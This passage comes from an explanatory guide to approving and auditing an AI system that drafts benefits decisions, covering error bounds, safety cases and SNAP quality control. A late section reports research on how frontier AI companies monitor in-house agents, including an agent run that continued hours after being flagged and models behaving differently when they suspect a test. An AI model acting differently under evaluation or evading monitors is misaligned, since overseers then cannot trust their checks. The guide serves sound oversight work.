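Each upper limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 5%. This is a Bonferroni correction. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same correction to bound the reliability of groups of AI agents without assuming that they fail independently.

The bound is conservative because it assumes that both true rates are at their upper limits at once. A common approximation that allows for this gives about 1.9%, still nearly twice the permitted maximum.

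Before testing, the office should decide whether the estimated error rate or its upper bound has to meet the limit. If only the estimate has to meet it, a system that errs at exactly the permitted rate will pass about half the time. If the upper bound has to meet it, many good systems will fail unless the office pays for large tests. A reasonable compromise is to apply the limit to the upper bound for full approval and to the estimate for a short pilot.

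### Adding a rule-based check

Many of the 18 unflagged errors broke a plain rule on dates or income limits. If a program that applies these rules removed half of the unflagged errors, the estimate would fall to 1.5% × 38% = 0.57%, or 114 wrong decisions a year, well within the limit. The bound would fall to 2.35% × 48% = 1.13%, just above the limit.

Even 1.13% is too low if the office used the same 18 drafts to estimate that the program removes half of the errors. In that case, the office should count the nine errors left in 600 drafts. The upper limit for that error rate is 2.8%, which puts the bound at 1.4%.

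The reviewers' catch rate may also change. Perhaps half the errors break a plain rule, and reviewers catch 90% of those and 34% of the others, which averages 62%. If the program removes the rule-breaking half, reviewers will miss 66% of the rest, and *e* will be 1.5% × 66% = 0.99%. The program would then prevent 30 wrong decisions a year instead of 114, because reviewers would have caught most of the errors it removes. The office therefore has to repeat the reviewer test with drafts that have passed the check.

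A second copy of the drafting model would probably add less than the program. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran an experiment with 18,000 missions in which two agents worked in sequence. When the agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an external specification can only check the work against itself. The benefits office's program has the benefit rules as its external specification.

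### From refusal to a limited pilot

The office could reject the system, which failed the test as it stood. Rejection is easy to defend, but it doesn't protect claimants if the existing process is worse. If officers working without AI get 3% of claims wrong, they will keep making 600 wrong decisions a year.

It could narrow the range of claims. Suppose that 120 of the 600 audited claims involved seasonal work, and that these produced 12 of the 18 unflagged errors. The other 480 claims, which the office calls ordinary, produced only six. This table gives the results if the program removes half of the errors in each group and reviewers always miss 38%:

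| Arrangement | Unflagged wrong drafts | Estimate of *e* | Wrong decisions a year | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 3.0% | 1.14% | 228 | 2.3% |
| All claims, with the program | 1.5% | 0.57% | 114 | 1.4% |
| Ordinary claims only | 1.25% | 0.48% | 76 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary claims only, with the program | 0.63% | 0.24% | 38 | 0.9% |

Only the last arrangement has a bound below 1%. However, the office chose it after seeing where the errors were, and with so few errors, some group of claims will look good by luck. The office needs to run a fresh test on the chosen group.

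Narrowing also leaves officers with 4,000 seasonal claims a year to decide by hand. If they get 5% wrong, that is 200 wrong decisions, compared with an estimated 152 if they used the system without the program. Narrowing would then improve the AI system's escape rate but increase the number of claimants who receive wrong decisions.

More testing is sensible when the estimate meets the limit but the bound does not. With the program in place, an audit of 1,800 drafts and a test with 200 seeded errors would lower the bound for all claims to 0.98% if the error rates stayed the same. Two experts would each spend half an hour on every one of the 1,200 extra drafts, which is 1,200 hours in total. Slightly worse results would still leave the bound above 1%.

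A limited pilot can provide this evidence while the system does some useful work. Over three months, the office could use the system, with the program, on 4,000 ordinary claims. The estimate implies about 10 wrong decisions, and the bound implies 35. This is the best choice for the office, mainly because only 0.63% of drafts contain an unflagged error, so the estimate would meet the limit even if reviewers caught nothing. This matters because the reviewers' catch rate is the least certain of the measured rates.

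Pilots can easily become permanent, because managers reassign staff and nobody wants to go back. A pilot's approval should therefore expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and holding back irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice.

Canada's federal government already matches safeguards to the possible harm. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules apply even when a system only supports an officer's decision. A department answers a questionnaire that places the project at one of four impact levels, depending partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. Projects at levels 2 to 4 need peer review, according to the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The law firm Osler says some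 may also need approval from the head of the department or the Treasury Board. The impact level reflects how a decision could affect people, so the department still has to measure separately how often the system is wrong.

### Severe errors and affected groups

The benefits office has a separate limit for decisions that wrongly end someone's housing support, which is at most 10 a year, or 0.05% of all decisions. The audit found no such error in 600 drafts, but that is too few drafts to show that the limit is met. The upper limit on the error rate after 600 drafts without an error is 0.61%, and multiplying it by 48% gives 0.3%, or up to 59 families a year.

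To show that the limit is met by auditing random drafts, the office would have to check almost 3,600 without finding a severe error. If housing claims, the only ones that can contain such an error, make up 5% of the work, auditing 177 housing drafts and finding none would give the same assurance. Until it has done so, the office should keep these claims out of the pilot.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) also recommend setting in advance a separate, tighter ceiling for serious harm. Weighting errors by severity is a poor substitute. Rabanser and colleagues score harm by AI agents by counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. If an office used these weights in its average, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately don't do, avoiding four minor delays could offset one lost home.

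The office also needs to look at each group of claimants. With the program in place, the estimate for all claims is 0.57%, but for seasonal claims, a fifth of the total, it is 1.9%.

The audit may provide almost no information about small groups. If 30 of the 600 drafts concerned claimants who needed an interpreter, and all 30 were right, the upper limit for unflagged wrong drafts in that group is 11.6%. The office can audit more of these claims or exclude them, but it can't report that the system works equally well for these claimants.

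### Testing the calculation itself

The confidence intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They don't cover the possibility that the tests measured the wrong thing, so the office should change its assumptions and see whether the decision changes too:

| Changed assumption | Estimate of *e* without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14% | 0.57% |
| Reviewers miss 30% of errors in ordinary claims and 70% in seasonal ones | 1.70% | 0.85% |
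| Reviewers catch only 40% of the model's own errors | 1.80% | 0.90% |
| Seasonal claims rise from 20% to 30% of the total | 1.47% | 0.74% |

The second row shows what happens if the errors that persuade the model also persuade the reviewer. Reviewers still miss 38% of seeded errors placed in random claims, so the test result is the same. But the model makes most of its errors in seasonal claims, where reviewers miss 70%. In general,

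*e* = average *u* × average *m* + cov(*u*, *m*)

where *u* is the chance that a claim of a given type has an unflagged wrong draft, *m* is the chance that reviewers miss an error in it, and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages leaves out the last term, which here adds 0.56 percentage points.

Researchers have long known about this problem, which *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* modelled for people who look for cancer on X-ray films with a computer's help. People and models seem to overlap less in what they get right than models do with one another. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images in a test of legal evidence. Correct answers correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between models. But a reviewer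 who has read a persuasive draft is no longer judging the case independently.

Amoei and colleagues propose directly measuring how often clinicians and the model are wrong on the same case. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases before they see the model's answers, and experts count the cases that both got wrong. In an illustrative audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the rate in the audit is 1.5% (95% interval 0.9% to 2.5%).

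The audit is a good idea, but Amoei and colleagues' suggested threshold of 1.2 times the figure expected from independent errors is impractical. By their calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The benefits office should set its limit on wrong decisions, because those are what harm claimants. It should also test officers with the draft in front of them, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for a second round.

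The third row allows for seeded errors that are easier to catch than natural ones. With the program, the estimate stays below 1% as long as reviewers catch at least a third of the remaining errors. The physicians who saw a model's own errors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment caught 34%, which would be barely enough. Seeding more errors would not settle whether reviewers catch enough natural ones, because if the seeded errors are too easy, a larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly prove that more data makes reliability bounds less trustworthy when the bounds rest on a wrong model of how failures are linked.

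The last row covers a change in next year's claims. With the program, the estimate still meets the requirement under each of these changes alone, but not under every combination. For example, if seasonal claims rise to 30% and reviewers miss 70% of the errors in them, *e* is 1.18%.

US states face this calculation in practice. From October 2027, they will have to pay part of the cost of food assistance if their payment error rate, which measures overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefits, is 6% or more. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated ways for staff to find errors before payment. He assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers would correct 80% of those flagged. Under his main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the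 scores with AI flags. The combination still cost less when he varied the assumptions over a wide range.

His result is a good reason to run a trial, but it isn't evidence that the flags work, because nobody had measured the two 80% rates. He also assumed that no flag could reveal income from a job the claimant never mentioned. State auditors find such errors because they interview claimants again. The benefits office's experts worked only from the files, so their 3% leaves out all such errors.

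### Writing a safety case

The approver now has a calculation and a list of ways it could be wrong. A safety case turns these into a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and links each claim to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, automotive and healthcare industries have since adopted them.

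*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a pattern for numerical limits. The top claim is that the system meets its limits in a given context. Below it come arguments for why these limits are the right ones, which measurements they depend on and how the measurements combine. The office's case for its pilot might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
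|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of decisions on ordinary claims will be wrong because of an escaped error | The claims below, and the multiplication that joins them | Errors concentrated where reviewers are weakest |
| At most 1.8% of drafts will contain an unflagged error after the program has run | Three such errors in 480 audited drafts | Mistakes in the answer key |
| Reviewers will miss at most 48% of these errors | 38 missed among 100 seeded errors | Natural errors that are harder to catch |
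| Claims during the pilot will resemble the audited ones | A comparison of claim types by month | A new benefit rule or a recession |

The last column makes the argument easier to attack, which is useful before approval. Someone who had no part in choosing the system should try to defeat each claim, and the office should record any objection it can't answer.

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They also object to writing the case only when a finished system is ready for release. In their comparison, aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because test flights don't crash. A benefits office can't redesign the vendor's model, but it can start the case before buying the system and use the weak claims to decide which checks and tests to pay for.

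A language model can now write a convincing safety case that nobody in the office understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the person who approves a system should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The approver should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For example, the office could ask its director what will happen to *e* if seasonal claims enter the pilot by mistake. The question takes five minutes, and a director who can't answer it should not approve the system. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried such tests on decision-makers.

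### The approval record

The safety case gives the office's reasons for approving the system. The approval record is shorter and specifies what the office approved, so that staff can tell whether the approval still applies. Pan and colleagues suggest similar headings for what they call a reliability case.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Drafts for ordinary claims for three months; no seasonal or housing claims; an officer signs every decision |
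| System | Exact versions of the model, prompt, document search and rule-checking program; flag threshold |
| Definition of error | A decision that the expert panel would not have accepted on the same file |
| Test data | 480 audited drafts and 100 seeded errors, with dates, selection method and graders |
| Result | Estimate 0.24%, bound 0.9%, limit 1% |
| Assumptions | Reviewers have 20 minutes per draft; staff put right every flagged error; the program works as well on new claims |
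| Conditions that end the approval | Any change to the system or the benefit rules; seasonal or housing claims found in the pilot; review time below 20 minutes; a severe error |
| Responsibility | Name of the approver, date, unresolved objections, and who can stop the system |

Each assumption should be specific enough for someone to notice when it fails. For example, staff might correct only 10 of every 12 flagged errors. In the original test on all claims, that would have meant another 67 wrong decisions a year, none of which count towards *e*. The record should also list departures from the test plan, so that later readers know if, for example, the office dropped 20 confusing files from the audit. The FDA's draft framework for drug submissions asks companies to list such departures, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025).

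Some conditions should end the approval automatically, because a manager under pressure will usually find a reason to continue. The clearest case is a new model version, because the audit results apply only to the old one. Amoei and colleagues call for a new audit after any material version change, and concede that this will be hardest where vendors update often. The office therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep the model version fixed during the pilot and give notice of any change.

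## Auditing decisions after approval

The benefits office approved its system based on a few hundred test cases. If the pilot goes well and the system starts drafting decisions on all 16,000 ordinary claims a year, the office will need to know how many wrong decisions it is sending out, including those nobody has reported.

### Why complaints and appeals are not enough

Complaints and appeals reveal only the errors that claimants suspect and have the time and confidence to challenge. Claimants who are overpaid also have little reason to complain.

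The office expected about 38 wrong decisions a year. If half of them favour the claimant, and one in five of the others leads to an appeal, the office will hear of about four through appeals. The number of appeals can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It may double if a charity starts helping claimants to appeal, or fall if the model writes more persuasive refusals.

The office can't estimate the escape rate *e* from complaints, but it should still read every one, because a single complaint can reveal a kind of error nobody thought to test for.

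### Deciding a random sample again

To find unreported errors, the office has to decide some of its cases a second time:

1. Software draws cases at random from all the decisions that officers signed, and managers can't swap out awkward files.
2. An auditor from outside the team receives each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the draft, the officer's verdict or the letter to the claimant.
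3. The auditor decides the case and writes down the reasons.
4. If the result differs from the signed decision, a panel reads the arguments for both results without knowing which one the office issued, and settles the case.
5. Staff then open the draft to see whether the error came from the model, the officer or somewhere else.

Auditors who see the verdict first may just confirm it. The last step is necessary because *e* includes only errors that began in a draft. The office should still count and correct the other errors.

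The panel matters because auditors also make mistakes. If they get 3% of cases wrong, they will wrongly dispute about 30 decisions in a sample of 1,000, perhaps ten times the number of real errors they find. An office that counted every disagreement as an error would greatly overestimate *e*. Auditors can also agree with a wrong decision, so the panel should decide a random sample of undisputed cases too.

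If the audit of 1,000 decisions confirms three escaped errors, the estimate of *e* is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. The whole interval is below the office's limit of 1%. An error rate of 0.3% means about 48 wrong decisions a year, but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 140.

This estimate doesn't require the office to multiply separate rates or to assume that seeded errors resemble real ones. At half an hour per file, the auditors need 500 hours, plus the panel's time. They could spread the work over the year at 20 files a week, but they would be slow to notice a sudden change. If *e* jumped to 2%, a month's 80 files would have a 20% chance of containing no errors.

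### Auditing severe cases more often

As in the accuracy test, a simple random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. Suppose that 1,600 of the 16,000 decisions stop a payment that a household already receives. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 of them. The office could instead audit 500 of these decisions and 500 of the rest, then give each audited case a weight equal to the number of decisions it represents:

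| Decision | Total | Audited | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a payment | 1,600 | 500 | 3.2 | 5 | 16 |
| Any other | 14,400 | 500 | 28.8 | 1 | 29 |

The estimated total is 45 wrong decisions, or 0.28%.

The office now has a much more precise error rate for stopped payments, 1% (interval 0.3% to 2.3%), but a less precise one for the other decisions. The one error found among those other decisions accounts for nearly two-thirds of the estimated total, so finding one more or one fewer would change that total substantially.

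The same method works for any group that worries the office, such as drafts with low confidence scores. But every decision must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the office never audits a certain kind of case, weighting cannot correct for the errors in those cases.

### Estimating what both auditors missed

Auditors who read drafts for unsound reasoning will overlook some of it. They can estimate how much with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals when they can't catch them all.

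Two auditors separately read the same 500 signed drafts. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second auditor has therefore found half of the first auditor's 40 errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 30 imply a total of 60. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two auditors found and *m* is the number they both found. Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 probably remain. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the total of about 50 to 70.

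The formula assumes that an error one auditor misses is no harder than average for the other to find, which is often false. Suppose the drafts contain another 40 errors from misreading the income rule, and both auditors misread it the same way. They would miss all of these errors, so one would still find 40 errors and the other 30, with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 60, although the true total is 100. The estimate is also too low, though by less, if both auditors find mainly the obvious errors.

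Auditors who divide the work cause the opposite problem. If one concentrates on dates and the other on income, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

An office should treat the estimate of remaining errors as a probable minimum when both auditors have the same training and work in the same way. It can include a few drafts with seeded errors to see which kinds both auditors miss. A low estimate is more convincing if the auditors come from different professions or organisations.

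### Quality control in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has a national system for deciding a sample of cases a second time. States run the program under the supervision of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits, and state auditors re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff review about half of those again.

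The federal reviews reveal mistakes by the state auditors, and USDA combines both sets of findings in a regression to calculate each state's payment error rate. Small discrepancies don't count, and the threshold in 2026 was $58 a month.

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. The rate had been 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). These rates aren't comparable with an office's 1% limit for *e* because they measure money instead of decisions and include errors by claimants and by officials who used no AI.

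States with a rate of 6% or more must submit a plan to correct the causes. So must states that complete less than 98% of their required reviews, which makes it harder to improve the rate by abandoning difficult cases. The cost sharing that starts in October 2027 applies from the same 6%. *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States*, by the Congressional Research Service (2026), gives the shares under current law:

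| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A Senate bill would delay the start by a year and later raise the highest share to 20%. It was still awaiting a floor vote in early November, according to KMUW's *A Farm Bill needs rural and urban support* (2026).

The audits aren't precise enough for these bands. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle bands are only two points wide. The audits can't reliably distinguish a state measured at 8.5% from one at 7.1%, but the first would pay twice the share. The new rule uses the estimate itself, whereas older SNAP penalties, which remain in force,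 apply only if the lower end of the interval is too high for two years in a row.

The payment error rate also doesn't rise when a state wrongly refuses an eligible family. States do audit a separate sample of refused and terminated cases, as a USDA notice explains, but the results go into a different rate that doesn't affect the new cost shares. A state can therefore save money by demanding more documents from everyone, even if some eligible families go without benefits as a result. Moynihan argues in *How the new Democratic Congress can ensure Americans have enough to eat* that this is already happening, and notes that enrolment has fallen by 13% since July 2025. The agriculture secretary attributes the fall to a better economy and less fraud. Whichever explanation is right, an office that rewards low error rates should count wrongful refusals in them.

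Supporters of the penalties can cite some improvement. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* reports that preliminary payment error rates for 2026 were lower than the 2025 rates in 38 states and Washington, D.C. That many declines are unlikely to be due to chance, although federal corrections could still reduce them. The Cato Institute objects to another part of the law, which lets states with error rates of 13.33% or more start paying later and so may reward them for keeping their rates that high.

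SNAP auditors also know more than the original official did. APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, notes that a case can be correct when the official decides it and still count as an error months later, because the auditors have new information. An office that tested its model's reasoning this way would mix reasoning errors with errors caused by missing information. It should first have auditors decide each case on the original file, then have them investigate some cases more fully to find what the file left out.

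Chohlas-Wood needed this kind of information for his November 2026 simulation of AI-assisted review. SNAP auditors record the cause of each error, so he could separate errors that are visible in the file, such as a mistyped wage, from those that aren't. In his data, 27 jurisdictions started with error rates of at least 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, statistical risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. When he assumed that AI could detect fewer kinds of error, flags alone brought only 14 below 6%. If the auditors had only reread the files, they would not have recorded the hidden errors, and the flags would have looked much more effective than they are likely to be.

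### Recording each defect

An audit is more useful if the office also records how each error got through. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" for companies that use AI to do AI research. For random samples of the AI's output, such as computer code, a company would record what review took place, how far AI helped the reviewers, what defects there were, how serious they were and when someone found them. A benefits office could keep a similar record, and should add who found the error and which version of the system produced the draft:

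| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Defect | The draft spread three months' income over a whole year |
| Severity | The household received no payments for six weeks |
| Human review | One officer, nine minutes, opened two of five linked documents |
| AI help with the review | A second model had checked the draft and raised no alarm |
| Time of discovery | Eleven weeks after the decision |
| Found by | Blind audit |
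| System | Versions of the model, prompt and rule-checking program |

Chan and colleagues recommend reporting the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, separately for each level of severity. If the office doubles the number of audits, it will find more defects even if the system is no worse, so it should report defects per audited decision. The time until discovery will also look too short for recent work, because errors that take a year to find aren't in the records yet.

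Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a defect, and that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. The office's records will therefore be most reliable for the kinds of error its auditors already know how to recognise.

### Reviewers at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models offer little evidence about their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how these companies supervise AI agents that do research in-house. Other AI systems monitor the agents and pass some cases to people. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50.

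Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting flaws in records of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the cases that the monitors flag. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The companies may have run tests that they haven't published.

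Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They point to US regulators, who require clinical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. They warn that such tests probably overstate the detection rate, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

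The agents' work is quite different from deciding a benefits claim. Still, an office looking for a catch rate from its model's developer won't find one that covers the whole chain of review.

### When to test again or stop

The approval record lists the conditions that end the approval, but staff need a way to notice when one of them occurs:

| Event | How staff notice it | Response |
|---|---|---|
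| New model version | Software records the version with every draft and blocks unknown ones | Test the new version before anyone uses it |
| New kinds of case | Monthly comparison with the cases in the original test | Officers decide the new kinds by hand until the office has tested them |
| Falling catch rate | Seeded errors | Test the reviewers again, reduce their caseload, and stop if *e* may exceed the limit |
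| One severe error | Audit, complaint or report from staff | Stop that kind of decision and investigate |

A falling catch rate is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If the office places 40 seeded errors among a quarter's 4,000 claims, reviewers who still catch 62% will find about 25 on average. The office could retest whenever they find 18 or fewer, which would cause a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. If the catch rate had really fallen to 40%, this rule would detect the drop in a given quarter about 79% of the time.

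If a random audit of 1,000 decisions finds one severe error, the estimate for all 16,000 decisions is about 16 such errors, though the true number could be as low as one or as high as about 90. If the office tolerates at most ten a year, this one error is good reason to stop that kind of decision until it knows the cause. It can resume if the cause was an isolated slip, such as a clerk opening the wrong file.

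An AI system can keep running after someone notices a problem. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. The benefits office handles 64 ordinary claims a day, so if a manager needs a week to approve a halt, officers will sign another 320 decisions in that time. The office should give someone on duty the power to stop the system, and practise deciding claims without it.

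### Reopening past decisions

When auditors find an error that the system is likely to repeat, the office has to check the decisions it has already issued for the same error, whether or not anyone has appealed.

An expert first writes an exact description of the affected cases, such as claims where the draft estimated yearly income from fewer than six months of payslips. Staff then search the files and drafts for matches. To do this, the office must have kept them, along with the version of the system that produced each draft.

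The search will miss some cases, so the auditors should check a random sample of the claims it left out. If the search finds 400 claims and the auditors find no affected case among 300 of the remaining 15,600, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the 15,600 are affected, which could still be about 150 people. A wider search or a larger sample would reduce the uncertainty.

An affected claim may still have been decided correctly. Some of the blood-pressure claims that raters had decided on one reading, for example, needed no correction. Officers should therefore decide each affected claim again from the evidence, without the system that made the error, starting with people who are still losing money or could lose their home.

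The office should write to everyone whose decision changes, explain the mistake, and pay what it owes without requiring an appeal. If the law sets a deadline for reopening decisions, the office's lawyers need to know it before approval, because an audit after the deadline can't help the claimant.

Overpayments are harder to handle than underpayments. SNAP rules require states to reimburse households they underpaid and to recover what they overpaid. An office with more discretion might reasonably decide not to recover money from people who reported everything correctly and have already spent it.

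The office can also use the reopened cases to check its auditors. If it audited 1,000 of its 16,000 decisions at random, that sample should include about 25 of the 400 affected claims. If the auditors accepted nearly all of the wrong decisions among those 25, they shared the model's misunderstanding, and the office's earlier estimate of *e* was too low.
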